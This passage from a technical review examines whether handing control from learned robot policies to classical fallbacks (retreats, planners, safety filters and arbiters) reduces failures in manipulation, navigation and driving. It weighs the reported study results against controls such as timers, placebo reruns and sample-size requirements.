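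| Servo, wrist first | 97% | 76% | 48% |
| Arm placed directly at the pose | 95% | 93% | 49% |

The servo that turned the wrist first beat Causeway at both earlier moments, and it doesn't need access to the network. Wang, Feng and colleagues treat the servos as references because both rely on external control, and the better one also relies on a hand-designed path. A robot with a planner already has the external control.

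The states in these tests came from other tasks, not from a planner's recovery, but the tolerances suggest a check before returning control to the policy. The gripper should be near a pose from the demonstrations, at a similar angle, and open or closed as the next phase requires. SkipVLA's hover pose serves this purpose. But the check covers only the arm. After the first task was complete, even placing the arm perfectly restored success to only 49%, because the finished task could leave the scene unlike the demonstrations.

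## Do handoffs triggered by doubt reduce failures in manipulation?

In simulation, handoffs triggered by doubt reduce failures on some tasks. The published gains range from under 2 percentage points for a strong policy to about 30 for a weak one. Much of the benefit comes from giving the robot a second try, and a timer can trigger that second try almost as well as a failure score. The evidence for handing the rest of the task to a motion planner is much weaker, and doing so lowered the success rate in the closest test described below.

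### What would a fair test look like?

The same policy can fail on one run and succeed on the next from an identical start. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 three times from each starting scene on four simulated two-armed tasks, without intervention. The three runs had mixed outcomes in 39% to 60% of scenes, depending on the task. A run that succeeds after a handoff might therefore have succeeded without it.

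To measure this, they ran every scene again without a handoff, as a placebo. On one task, hitting a block with a hammer, π0.5 succeeded in 54% of runs. Scaled to 1,000 runs, the results are:

| Second run of the same scenes | Of 460 failures, now succeed | Of 540 successes, now fail | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handoffs (placebo) | 199 | 199 | 540 |
| With handoffs | 292 | 157 | 675 |

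Counting only rescues overstates the benefit of handoffs, because 292 failures become successes with handoffs but 199 do so without any help. The net gain of 135 is sound because the placebo's rescues and losses cancel out. The same caution applies to the earlier formula for when a handoff is worthwhile, which treats each run as bound to fail or succeed.

To show that the failure score is useful, a study has to compare score-triggered handoffs with handoffs to the same fallback that happen equally often but at random times. Comparing them with the unaided policy isn't enough. If the robot does just as well with random handoffs, the score has contributed nothing. None of the six studies below ran exactly this control, but two used a timer and one picked at random among the available actions.

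Both conditions in the test also need the same time limit. When Landeg and Tambe doubled the limit on a set of long simulated tasks, three unaided policies gained 2.3 to 3.7 points from the extra time alone.

Then there is the number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

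runs. For 70% and 85%, that is $7.84 \times 0.3375 / 0.0225 \approx 118$, so about 120 runs with handoffs and 120 without. Many robot studies use 20. With 20 runs in each arm, a true difference of this size would come out as significant only about one time in five. SkipVLA's rise from 14 to 17 successes in 20 on block stacking is exactly such a case. Smaller differences need far more runs, and a rise from 94.7% to 96.3% takes about 2,600 per arm.

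Starting both arms of the comparison from the same scenes can reduce these numbers, but only if the scene largely determines the outcome. Both arms should also run in the same session. Sheng and colleagues launched the hammer test eleven times with identical code and scenes, and the unaided success rate varied by 14.5 points between launches. By their estimate, chance would produce a spread of about 9 points if the runs were independent, and they don't identify a cause for the rest.

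### Retracing the arm's path

Landeg and Tambe had enough runs to measure small effects. When their detector predicts a failure, the arm retraces its recent path and the same policy tries again. They ran each policy 2,500 times with handoffs and 2,500 times without on each of four suites of simulated LIBERO tasks. Steps spent retreating counted towards the time limit. These are the results on LIBERO-Long, the suite with the longest tasks (also called LIBERO-10):

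| Policy | Failures without handoffs | Failures with handoffs | Gain in success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 975 | 790 | 7.4 points (4.5 to 10.3) |
| π0-FAST | 367 | 190 | 7.1 points (5.9 to 8.3) |
| π0.5 | 132 | 92 | 1.6 points (0.1 to 3.1) |

SmolVLA gained 5.1 points on one of the three shorter suites. The other eight results ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.3. Landeg and Tambe chose each policy's settings using three of the five batches of LIBERO-Long runs. On the other two batches, SmolVLA and π0-FAST gained as much as before, but π0.5 gained only 0.7 points.

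The detector raised an alarm in all but 23 of SmolVLA's 790 failed runs, so the robot nearly always got a second try and then failed again. An alarm can come too late or for the wrong reason, but a better fallback might still prevent some of these failures, while a more sensitive detector could hardly help.

On a second benchmark, MetaWorld, SmolVLA succeeded in 72.3% of runs, and all twelve versions of the handoff rule raised that figure, by 2.4 to 5.2 points. A separate comparison there suggests that a better way of returning the arm to its earlier position could increase the gain. Retracing the path gained 2.8 points, while having the simulator place the arm directly in that position gained 5.7. A real robot can't make this instantaneous jump, which is also more exact than retracing, and the comparison doesn't show whether the speed or the exactness mattered.

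The tests did not include retreats at random times, and they report only the net change in successes. A separate analysis of recorded π0.5 runs gives a rough idea of how often the detector raises false alarms. At the threshold used for the handoffs, it flagged 80% of the failing runs and 2% of the successful ones. Since only 135 of the 2,772 runs failed, that is about 108 correct alarms and 53 false ones.

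The earlier gain formula shows why even a few false alarms matter for a strong policy. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure, so if handoffs turned 1% of its successes into failures, they would cause more failures than they could prevent, even if they rescued every failed run.

### Is a failure score better than a timer?

Sheng and colleagues compared two triggers with the same fallback. Their monitor raises an alarm when the arm nearly stops moving after a set time $T$. Their timer ignores the motion and triggers the fallback at $T$ in every run that is still going. Both use

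$$T = 1.2 \times p_{75},$$

where $p_{75}$ is the time by which three-quarters of successful training runs have finished (with a minimum of 100 steps). For the hammer task, $T$ is 148 steps.

They also compared two fallbacks, each of which controls the arm for 40 steps and then returns it to π0.5. One is a script that moves the joints back to where they were 120 steps earlier. The other is a small neural network trained on rescues that a motion planner had worked out in simulation. On the hammer task, with 972 pairs of runs for each combination, the success rate changed as follows:

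| Trigger | Fallback | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Learned corrector | +13.5 points |
| Monitor | Scripted retreat | +14.9 points |
| Timer | Scripted retreat | +15.3 points |

Pausing the arm, or sending it the same fixed command every time, changed the success rate by less than 2 percentage points in 324 pairs. So interrupting the policy isn't enough, and the arm has to move back. But Sheng and colleagues detected no added benefit from the learned corrector or the monitor, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same result. They don't claim the versions are equivalent, because some of the intervals still allow differences of more than 5 points.

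The timer does well because elapsed time itself predicts failure. Most successful runs finish by $T$, so the timer never interrupts them. The monitor in this test was also simple, so a score based on the policy's internal features might do better.

On the other three tasks, the learned corrector changed the success rate by +0.6, +2.3 and −0.8 points, none of them distinguishable from zero. The monitor was not the cause, since it flagged all 208 failures in a separate set of 400 unaided runs over the four tasks. On one of the three tasks, placing an object to the left of another, the scripted retreat even seemed to cause failures in runs that would have succeeded. The share of successes that turned into failures was 12.6 points higher than in the placebo, though the interval runs from 0.8 to 24.2.

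Handoffs triggered by a better failure score did beat handoffs triggered by a timer in a test with a different fallback. *VLA Handover* (Nishio, 2026) runs SmolVLA on the robot and hands control to the much larger π0.5 on a server when SmolVLA seems likely to fail. The alarm goes off only when two scores are high at once. One measures how unfamiliar the scene is, and the other how much 16 sampled action chunks disagree. After an alarm, a simple controller opens the gripper, lifts the arm and returns it to its starting pose. π0.5 then controls the robot until the end of the run.

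These are the success rates on the four LIBERO suites, all in simulation:

| Suite (runs) | SmolVLA alone | Timer | Alarm, no arm reset | Alarm with arm reset | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (500) | 83.8% | 91.6% | 89.0% | 94.4% | 96.8% |
| Goal (300) | 76.3% | 87.0% | 77.7% | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| Spatial (300) | 67.3% | 80.7% | 80.0% | 89.7% | 94.0% |
| Long (500) | 35.0% | 64.2% | 48.4% | 63.6% | 93.2% |

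On the first three suites, handoffs gained 10.6, 14.7 and 22.4 points over SmolVLA alone, and the alarm beat the timer by 2.8, 4.0 and 9.0 points. On LIBERO-Long, the timer did as well as the alarm. The counts for LIBERO-Object show where the alarm's advantage came from:

| | Timer (step 150) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA's 81 failures: rescued | 64 | 53 |
| SmolVLA's 419 successes: interrupted | 97 | 28 |
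| SmolVLA's 419 successes: lost | 25 | 0 |
| Total successes in 500 runs | 458 | 472 |

The timer rescued more failures, but it also interrupted far more good runs and caused a quarter of them to fail. The alarm had higher overall success because it interrupted fewer good runs. Setting the timer later, at step 200, narrowed the gap by raising success to 93.6%, though Nishio added that setting after seeing the test results. At its most sensitive setting, the alarm interrupted 382 good runs, 75 of which failed, and overall success fell to 82.8%, slightly below SmolVLA alone.

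### How much is due to the second try?

Nishio's gains come from combining an alarm, an arm reset and a stronger policy. The reset accounts for a large part of them. Without it, the gains on the first three suites shrink from 10.6, 14.7 and 22.4 points to 5.2, 1.4 and 12.7. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a short classical motion can help a learned policy after an alarm. It also fits the earlier finding that policies often fail when they start with the arm where another task left it.

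Nishio's experiment lacks a control in which SmolVLA itself tries again after the reset. Landeg and Tambe's results suggest that this would improve success less than having the larger model try. When their SmolVLA retraced its path and tried again, its success rate changed by −0.2, +1.3 and +5.1 percentage points on the same three suites. This is only weak evidence that much of Nishio's gain comes from the larger model, because the two studies used different versions of SmolVLA and different return motions.

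On LIBERO-Long, the larger model, π0.5, succeeded in 93% of runs that it controlled from the start, but in only 49% of those it took over partway through. The runs it takes over are probably harder than average, some can no longer succeed, and less time remains. The time limit matters on the short tasks too. With LIBERO-Object's default limit of 280 steps, handoffs raised the success rate only from 82.0% to 82.4%, because a successful run with a handoff typically took about 306 steps.

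In Nishio's test, π0.5 alone was more reliable than handoffs on every suite. The handoffs were meant to reduce use of the server, and on the first three suites the robot sent 49% to 77% fewer requests.

A full restart also gives the robot a second try. Sheng and colleagues calculated from the placebo runs that their robot's success rate on the hammer task would rise by about 20 percentage points if it could recognise a failed run at the end, put every object back and start again. They didn't test this. The gain is in the same range as those from their best handoffs, so an arbiter may add little where a failure does no damage and someone can reset the scene.

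*ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied the quality of the fallback while keeping the detection method the same. Its system gives a vision-language model five images taken 15 seconds apart and prompts it to identify what has gone wrong. If the model identifies a known type of failure, such as a can dropped beside the bin, a small network trained for that failure adds corrections to the VLA policy's commands. The policy always keeps some control, so this is closer to blending than to switching.

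Hu and colleagues tested a mobile robot on three tasks, with 20 runs each: packing a toolbox, sorting vegetables and throwing away soda cans. In simulation, π0.5 alone succeeded in 22 of the 60 runs, the full system in 40, and a version with the same detection but simpler training for the corrections in 29. The gain from 29 to 40 therefore comes from better training for the corrections, although 60 runs are barely enough to distinguish the two versions. On the physical robot, the full system succeeded in 37 of 60 runs, which they report is 18 points above their baselines.

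That is a large improvement for a weak policy, but the comparison doesn't include corrections at random times or a plain second attempt. How many otherwise successful runs the corrections ruined also can't be determined from the success rates. The method takes images 15 seconds apart, so it is better suited to a can that has fallen over than to one that is slipping out of the gripper.

### Comparing the fallback with carrying on

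A high failure score indicates that the policy may fail, but not whether the fallback would do any better. *ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the options directly instead of using a threshold. At each decision, the robot can let the policy continue, move its head camera and query the policy again, or have a motion planner bring the gripper to the object for a new grasp. A learned model predicts how the scene would look 64 steps later in each case, a second network scores the progress, and the robot takes the option with the highest score. The policy resumes control after a planned grasp.

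They tested this with π0.5 on five simulated tasks. In some runs the object slid 4 centimetres early on, and in others a thin pillar hid it from the camera. The table gives successes out of 30:

| How the robot chose | Undisturbed | Object moved | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy always continues | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Camera moves on a fixed schedule | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| Planner re-grasps on a fixed schedule | 21 | 10 | 3 |
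| Random choice | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| Predicted progress | 23 | 10 | 8 |
| Best option, known from simulation | 25 | 11 | 8 |

Random interventions barely helped, so it matters which option the robot takes and when. Moving the camera on a schedule led to a net loss of five successes in the undisturbed runs, and re-grasping on a schedule led to a net loss of two when the object was hidden. These losses include chance variation.

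When there was a disturbance, the robot succeeded in 18 of 60 runs with handoffs based on predicted progress, compared with 8 with the policy alone and 13 with scheduled re-grasping. The improvement over the policy alone is probably real, but could be anywhere from about 2 to 31 percentage points. The lead over scheduled re-grasping could easily be due to chance.

In the last row of the table, the simulator tried every option and picked the one that made the most progress, but the robot still failed in 41 of the 60 disturbed runs. Wen and colleagues had come within one success of that result, so choosing better among the same three options would have helped very little, and the robot needed better options or a better policy to return to.

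The method also improved the success rate on a real two-armed robot that moved sponges and inserted cans, in all four settings, with 30 runs per method in each. But it is far too slow to protect a person nearby, because computing one decision took 1.4 seconds on average, not counting the time to move the camera and look for the object.

Doubt can also improve the policy's actions without a handoff. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) draws ten action chunks from π0 and uses a trained score to choose the one likely to be closest to what a human demonstrator would do. On LIBERO-Object, with 300 runs per method, success rose from 56% to 73%. Choosing randomly among the ten gave 57%, so the extra samples alone didn't help. Averaging the ten, however, gave 66%. Drawing ten chunks instead of one raised the time per query from 121 to 231 milliseconds.

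This gain is larger than most gains from handoffs, but π0 was weak in this test, so it had more room to improve. Better selection also can't help when all ten chunks share the same mistake. It would make sense to try selection first and hand over only if even the best chunk looks bad, although none of these studies tested that combination.

### What if a planner takes over the rest of the task?

None of the six studies tests using a confidence score to decide when a full motion planner should take over the rest of a VLA policy's task. Sheng and colleagues came closest. In one version of their hammer test, whenever the stall monitor raised an alarm, the cuRobo planner took over from π0.5 and tried to finish the task without handing control back. The planner read the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, which a real robot cannot do.

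With handoffs triggered by doubt, the success rate in the hammer test fell by about 15 points. More than half of the runs that had succeeded without a handoff now failed, compared with 37% in the placebo. In a second test, which involved placing one object to the left of another, the success rate fell by 2.2 points. Sheng and colleagues didn't save the individual results of the hammer test, so they treat its result as evidence that handoffs lowered the success rate, but not of how much.

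Exact positions evidently weren't enough. The planner followed scripted routines for grasping, placing, retreating and handling objects that had fallen over. When Sheng and colleagues used it to produce training examples, most of the rescues they accepted had worked in only one or two of three attempts. Alarms also tend to come when a geometric plan is hard to carry out, for example when a grasp is half finished or an object is tilted. The test doesn't separate these causes.

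Planners did better in these studies when they handled less of the task. In Wen and colleagues' test, the planner only moved the gripper to the object and closed it. Nishio's controller, which is simpler than a planner, only returned the arm to its start. In both cases a learned policy did the rest. SkipVLA and MPVI divide the work in a similar way, but their handoffs aren't triggered by doubt. The tasks and robots differ too much for a direct comparison, but the pattern favours short planned motions that leave the contact to a learned policy.

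A direct test would use the same policy and failure score to compare a planner that finishes the task with one that only moves the arm to a good starting pose. It would also need a control condition in which a timer triggers the handoff. Detecting a 15-point difference from a 70% success rate would take about 120 runs per condition, which is feasible in simulation but laborious on a real arm.

### Finishing the task and avoiding harm

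Nearly all of the results above count finished tasks, so a robot that spills a cup while retreating and then completes its task counts as a success, while one that stops safely before touching anything counts as a failure. Hu and colleagues ended a physical run if the robot hit something it shouldn't, but in a success rate, a collision like that and an unfinished task both count simply as failures.

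Lyu and colleagues did count a physical hazard when they ran π0 on a real arm near the edge of its workspace, where it repeatedly triggered a protective stop, the arm's built-in safety halt. Their monitor pauses the robot when the Mahalanobis distance of the policy's internal features crosses a threshold. All 20 runs without the monitor ended in a protective stop, compared with 4 of 20 with it. The monitor halted the other 16 before the arm reached the danger zone.

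Twenty runs are plenty to show an effect this large. But the fallback was a halt, so the monitor didn't complete any of the 16 tasks. The arm's own safety system had already caught every case without the monitor, so the benefit was an earlier stop. The edge trials also included no runs that would have gone well, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, and a monitor that halted every run at the first step would have prevented all 20 protective stops.

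Retreats that helped in simulation could do harm on a real robot. Landeg and Tambe note that the arm may push objects further out of place as it retraces its path. Sheng and colleagues warn that a retreat at the wrong moment, which in simulation only makes the run fail, could cause a collision on hardware. They did not test any physical safety limits. A robot that retreats because of doubt would therefore still need to check the way back for obstacles, and for people who weren't there when the arm first came through.

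## Do handoffs reduce failures in navigation and driving?

Handoffs have helped mobile robots leave blocked paths, stay close to a planned route and crash less often, but most of the evidence comes from learned controllers much narrower than VLA policies. The networks in the three robot studies below turn sensor readings into motion commands and don't take instructions in words. MPVI let a VLA policy drive, but its planner took over according to the phase of the task, not because the policy was uncertain or the robot was in danger. There is less evidence for cars. The one controlled driving test below ran in a simple simulator and mainly measured completed missions, not collisions.

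### Backing away from an unfamiliar scene

In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) added a failure score and a set of hand-written recovery moves to two existing navigation networks. DECISION follows paths, and GNM drives towards a place shown in a photo. Both learned by imitating human drivers.

Wang and colleagues retrained the networks from scratch with one extra requirement. Each network compresses an image into a set of numbers before it chooses an action, and training now also pushed the distribution of those numbers towards a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Unfamiliar images tend to produce numbers further from that curve. If the numbers for an image have means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, the failure score is

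$$s = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right).$$

A number with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to the score, while one with mean 3 and variance 1 adds 4.5.

The compression should keep mainly what matters for steering, so a new carpet should raise the score less than a closed door would. Harmless changes would then cause fewer false alarms than they do with a plain distance score. In one example, the method traced the alarm to a closed door, while a detector trained only to reconstruct images highlighted the floor's texture.

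Functional conformal prediction sets the threshold from normal drives, cut into segments of equal length. Wang and colleagues treat the segments as exchangeable because they don't overlap. But segments from one drive share the same building and light, so the intended false-alarm rate may not hold in a new building. The rate also applies to a single segment, so the chance of at least one false alarm can be higher over a long drive.

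After an alarm, the robot works out which part of the image raised the score. If that part is on the left or right, the robot turns away from it. Otherwise, the robot backtracks by replaying its recent commands in reverse. If repeated attempts don't end the alarm, it stops and calls for help.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a four-legged Spot robot. They caused a failure after about eight seconds of normal driving, in 20 trials per situation. For comparison, they ran a version of DECISION with the same alarms that chose its recovery moves at random. The table gives the number of trials, out of 20, in which the robot detected the problem and responded correctly:

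| Situation | Correct response | DECISION, aimed recovery | DECISION, random recovery | GNM, aimed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras go black | Call for help | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Dead end | Call for help | 19 | 15 | – |
| Blocked path with a way out | Get free | 15 | 11 | – |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | Back off or turn, then go on | 17 | 11 | 14 |
| Goal photo shows an unreachable place | Call for help | – | – | 19 |

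In three of the five situations, the right response was to give up and get human help. In the other two, which DECISION could resolve by itself, it succeeded in 32 of 40 trials with aimed moves and 22 of 40 with random ones. This difference is probably real, and it fits the finding from manipulation that the choice of fallback matters as well as the alarm.

Every robot in these trials had some form of recovery switched on, though, and DECISION alone might sometimes have got free, for example because the pedestrian in front of it walked on. The trials are therefore good evidence that aimed moves beat random ones, but they don't measure how many failures recovery prevents. Because every trial included a failure, they also don't measure how often the robot would interrupt a drive that was going well.

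With each network, the alarm never went off in 2 of the 20 trials with a moving obstacle. A 10% miss rate is tolerable when the robot might get stuck in a corner, but not when it might hit someone. Backtracking is also risky, because the robot's three cameras covered only 140 degrees and probably didn't show the path behind it.

DECISION with the recovery moves also completed a 300-metre route through a cluttered indoor plaza and a park without human help, getting out of clutter, out of a corner and away from a railing on the way. The result is encouraging, but this was a single case study without a comparison run, so it does not measure any reduction in failures.

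### Keeping a robot within a metre of its path

A robot that delivers parcels along a pavement has a simpler safety limit, because engineers can state it as a distance from the planned path. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used a Simplex arbiter to keep a wheeled robot within 1 metre of its path. The fallback is pure pursuit, a classical method that steers along an arc towards a point ahead on the path.

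The arbiter needs the recoverable set, which depends on the path ahead. Suppose the robot is half a metre to the left of the path and heading further left. The fallback can recover if the path bends left, towards the robot, but may be unable to if the path bends right. A single set that is safe for every bend would make the arbiter intervene in both cases.

Jäger and colleagues therefore computed separate sets for different curvatures before the robot drove, which took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback. During the drive, the arbiter predicts where the next command will take the robot and checks the predicted position and heading against the sets for the upcoming bends. It returns control once the robot is close to the path and pointing along it. Each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, well within the 50 milliseconds between commands.

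The arbiter could also choose between two versions of the fallback. The slower one, at 1 metre per second, can recover from more positions, while the faster one, at 1.5 metres per second, usually gets back to the path sooner. An idealised simulation reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per version, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. With both fallbacks available, the arbiter let the main controller drive until the robot was 0.44 metres off the path on average, compared with 0.39 or 0.41 metres with only one fallback.

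The real robot behaved much worse at first. Jäger and colleagues injected 5 to 10 faults for each setting while it drove in circles, and varied how far ahead the arbiter predicted. Added up over the three fallback arrangements and three curvatures, the results are:

| Prediction ahead | Times the fallback took over | Times the robot broke the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
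| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

A prediction of 0.05 seconds had been enough in simulation because the simulated robot moved exactly as predicted by the equations used to compute the recoverable sets. Those equations don't account for the real robot's wheel slip or the delay in its motors' response.

Predicting further ahead compensates for this by triggering the switch earlier, but the margin comes from trial and error, not the proof. Even the 70 takeovers without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of about 4%. All three violations at 0.50 seconds occurred when the arbiter could choose between the two fallbacks, a refinement that had helped in the idealised simulation.

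In their last test, Jäger and colleagues trained a network to imitate a person driving the robot and let it drive an urban test track three times, with a prediction horizon of 0.60 seconds. Excluding the start and end of the track, the fallback took over about once per run, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. They report no run without the arbiter, so the network might have stayed within the one-metre limit by itself. The fault tests are stronger evidence that the handoffs work, because the faults were real and only a handoff that came early enough kept the robot within the limit.

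The limit also covers just one hazard. A robot that follows its path perfectly can still run into a person standing on it.

### Fewer crashes, more stalls

A drone in a mine or a forest has to avoid obstacles that may be missing from its map. *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (Dharmadhikari, Khedekar and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that uses three layers to avoid them. A classical planner finds a path through a map that the drone builds as it flies. A local controller then follows the path using the latest depth readings, and a control barrier filter corrects the controller's commands if the drone gets too close to an obstacle.

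The user can choose between two local controllers. One is a small network, trained by reinforcement learning, that turns depth readings and the drone's motion directly into accelerations. The other is a hybrid, in which a network estimates the distance to nearby obstacles and a classical optimiser chooses the motion. The hybrid only plans motions that let the drone brake to a hover within the space it can see. Neither controller is a VLA policy. The software can also send camera images to a vision-language model with questions such as whether an object is blocking a door, but in the tests an answer took 5.7 seconds on average, and the model didn't steer the drone.

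Dharmadhikari and colleagues tested both controllers with and without the filter in simulated corridors full of spheres. They ran each combination of controller, obstacle density and response lag 20 times. The lag represents the time a real drone needs to tilt before it can accelerate.

With no lag, one unfiltered controller crashed in 1 of 20 runs (5%) in the densest corridor and the other in 2 of 20 (10%). The filter eliminated these crashes, though there were too few to prove much. Instead of crashing, the drone stopped in front of the obstacles and stayed there, so it still didn't complete the flight.

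At a lag of 0.10 seconds, the upper end of what Dharmadhikari and colleagues consider realistic, the filter lowered the crash rate for both controllers in the dense corridors. With the filter, the hybrid controller crashed in at most 20% of runs in any corridor, but the purely learned one still crashed in 10% to 85% of runs in the dense ones. At 0.25 seconds, both controllers crashed in at least 85% of runs in the densest corridor, even with the filter. The choice of controller therefore mattered even when a filter was used, which is a reason not to rest the whole safety case on the filter.

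A filter can't replace a controller's own obstacle avoidance, as a flight through a real forest showed. With the filter and either local controller, the drone reached a point 38 metres away. When the researchers switched off the hybrid controller's obstacle avoidance and left only the filter, the drone didn't hit anything but got stuck among the trees. In a mine passage 1.5 metres wide, the drone briefly oscillated because the local controller kept pushing it forward while the filter pushed it away from the walls.

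The local controllers also helped when the classical planner's path was blocked. In a university basement, the researchers moved an obstacle into the drone's path after the planner had finished and didn't let it plan again. They did this twice with each controller, and all four times the controller, which had a learned component, steered the drone around the obstacle. An arbiter that always chose the planner's path over the learned policy would have done worse in these cases.

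The field missions show that the software works outside the laboratory. But each was a single flight without a comparison, and the filter's interventions don't prove that the drone would otherwise have crashed. Not every mission used all the layers. The drone explored a ship's hold with the local safety layers switched off, and the missions with a legged robot used neither the learned controllers nor the filter.

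### A production car with two driving systems

Some cars now combine learned and classical driving systems in a similar way. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that its DRIVE AV software would reach US roads in the Mercedes-Benz CLA by the end of the year. An end-to-end learned system does the main driving, including interpreting traffic, choosing lanes and making turns. A classical safety system runs in parallel and, according to NVIDIA, provides redundancy and keeps the car within defined limits. The software provides level 2 driver assistance, so a person must supervise it at all times.

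"End-to-end" means that learned models handle every step from sensor input to the driving decision. An end-to-end car doesn't necessarily have a VLA policy, which would also take instructions in words. NVIDIA has a family of VLA driving models called Alpamayo, but the announcement doesn't connect it with the CLA.

The announcement also does not define the arbiter. The classical system could take over the steering, veto individual commands or only apply the brakes. It could act when the learned system is unsure, when a collision is near, or both. These designs would fail in different ways. For example, a veto based on distance would stop the car from hitting a cyclist but not from taking the wrong exit.

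NVIDIA points out that the CLA earned five stars from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, and that its active safety features contributed. The rating covers the whole car, so it doesn't measure how often the classical system overrules the learned one, whether it does so in time, or whether the car would have done worse without it. A car with good automatic braking and a poor arbiter could still earn a high rating.

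A direct test would compare collisions with the classical system switched on and off. On real roads this would take an enormous amount of driving. Suppose the learned system alone caused one collision per million miles and the handoffs cut that by half. With the same statistical standards as for the manipulation trials, each condition would need about

$$7.84 \times \frac{1 + 0.5}{(1-0.5)^2} \approx 47 \text{ million miles}.$$

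Nobody could responsibly drive half of those miles with the safety system off. Disengagements, when a person takes over, are more frequent and so easier to count, but harder to interpret. A driver may take over before the arbiter would have acted, or because the arbiter braked for no reason. NVIDIA's announcement contains no figures of either kind. A more practical test would be to replay the same dangerous situations in a simulator with and without the arbiter.

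### Catching a wrong route

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) ran a similar comparison for a different failure. They asked whether an arbiter that checks only for danger would also catch commands that make the car fail its mission. For example, if a car has fuel for 10 kilometres and its destination is 8 kilometres away through a required checkpoint, a detour that adds 3 kilometres may be safe, but the car will run out of fuel before it arrives.

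Their monitor simulates each command a few steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, miss a checkpoint, enter a forbidden zone, or use too much of its budget. The fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

Tsai and Hariri deliberately corrupted the planner's commands in a highway simulator and compared several arbiters over 108 runs each:

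| What the arbiter checks | Missions completed | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 0 |
| Driving safety, with a Simplex switch | 44% | 1.4 |
| Driving safety, predicted ahead | 48% | 2.8 |
| Mission rules, at the current moment only | 44% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety and mission rules, predicted ahead | 73% | 5.4 |

The Simplex switch made no difference to the number of completed missions, because the corrupted commands were mostly safe to carry out. Checking the mission rules without looking ahead didn't help either, even with 30 interventions per run, because once the car had broken a rule it was usually too late to repair the mission. The car completed 52% of its missions when the monitor looked one step ahead and 72% when it looked four steps ahead. Looking further ahead added almost nothing.

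The planner in these runs followed fixed rules. In a smaller test, Tsai and Hariri replaced it with a network trained by reinforcement learning to choose among five actions, such as changing lane or slowing down. This network is far narrower than a VLA policy. The network completed 10 of 36 missions by itself, 9 with the Simplex switch, and 27 with the full monitor.

The gain is large, but the test favours the monitor. The researchers gave it the exact checkpoints, forbidden zones and budget, and chose faults that violate those rules. If a VLA policy misunderstands "drop me at the side entrance", it breaks no written rule that the monitor could check. The 108 runs also came from only three random seeds, so they may be less varied than 108 independent runs would be.

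Tsai and Hariri list 30 failed runs with the full monitor, and 24 of them involved a failure of driving safety. They don't give the same count for the other arbiters, so we also can't tell whether the monitor reduced such failures, increased them or made no difference.

In all 30 failed runs, the fallback had taken over at some point but hadn't saved the mission. Slowing down in the same lane can't bring a car back to a checkpoint it is about to miss. A fallback that could plan a new route might rescue some of those runs, whereas a more sensitive monitor would rescue few. Wen and colleagues similarly found that their robot arm would benefit more from better options than from a better way of choosing among them.

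### Why navigation suits handoffs, and where it doesn't

MPVI's planner drove better than its VLA policy on most tasks, but a planner that took over the rest of a hammering task made performance worse. This is probably because a planner can often complete a whole navigation task, but not a whole manipulation task. In navigation, the goal is a position, the obstacles are shapes to avoid, and a distance sensor directly measures whether the robot is about to hit something. In manipulation, the planner can bring the gripper to a block, but then it has to hand over the grasp.

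Returning control to the learned controller is also easier. Once a robot is back in the middle of its path and facing the right way, its training data probably include many examples of that situation, wherever it was before. A robot arm that returns to its starting pose, however, may still face objects that have moved.

The robot can also usually stop. A delivery robot that halts on an empty pavement does no harm and has time to plan a new path or wait for a person. False alarms therefore matter less, and the arbiter can use a lower threshold than it could for an arm holding a cup of coffee.

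On a fast road, stopping is dangerous. Suppose a car's fallback brakes to a halt in its lane just after a bend, and the driver behind, travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), first sees it from 80 metres away. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², stopping takes

$$30 \times 1.5 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 6} = 120 \text{ m},$$

so the second car hits the first at about 79 km/h. If the fallback had slowed to 15 m/s and kept going, the driver behind would have needed a gap of only 41 metres to match its speed. But to keep going, the fallback has to see the lane and the traffic. If it took over because the cameras failed, it may be able to do neither. The car then needs separate sensors good enough to reach the hard shoulder, and "stop" becomes a driving task of its own.

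A drone stops by hovering, which requires a good estimate of its own position. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover at all. A drone also needs more room to brake than the simple formula gives, because it doesn't respond at once. At 2 m/s, a drone that brakes at 2 m/s² would stop in 1 metre with no lag, but needs about 1.44 metres with a lag of 0.25 seconds. The gaps between the spheres in the densest simulated corridor were only half a metre wide, so it isn't surprising that the filter failed there. Because hovering also drains the battery, the planner in the Unified Autonomy Stack checks before every new path whether the drone would still have enough time to fly home afterwards, and sends it home if not.

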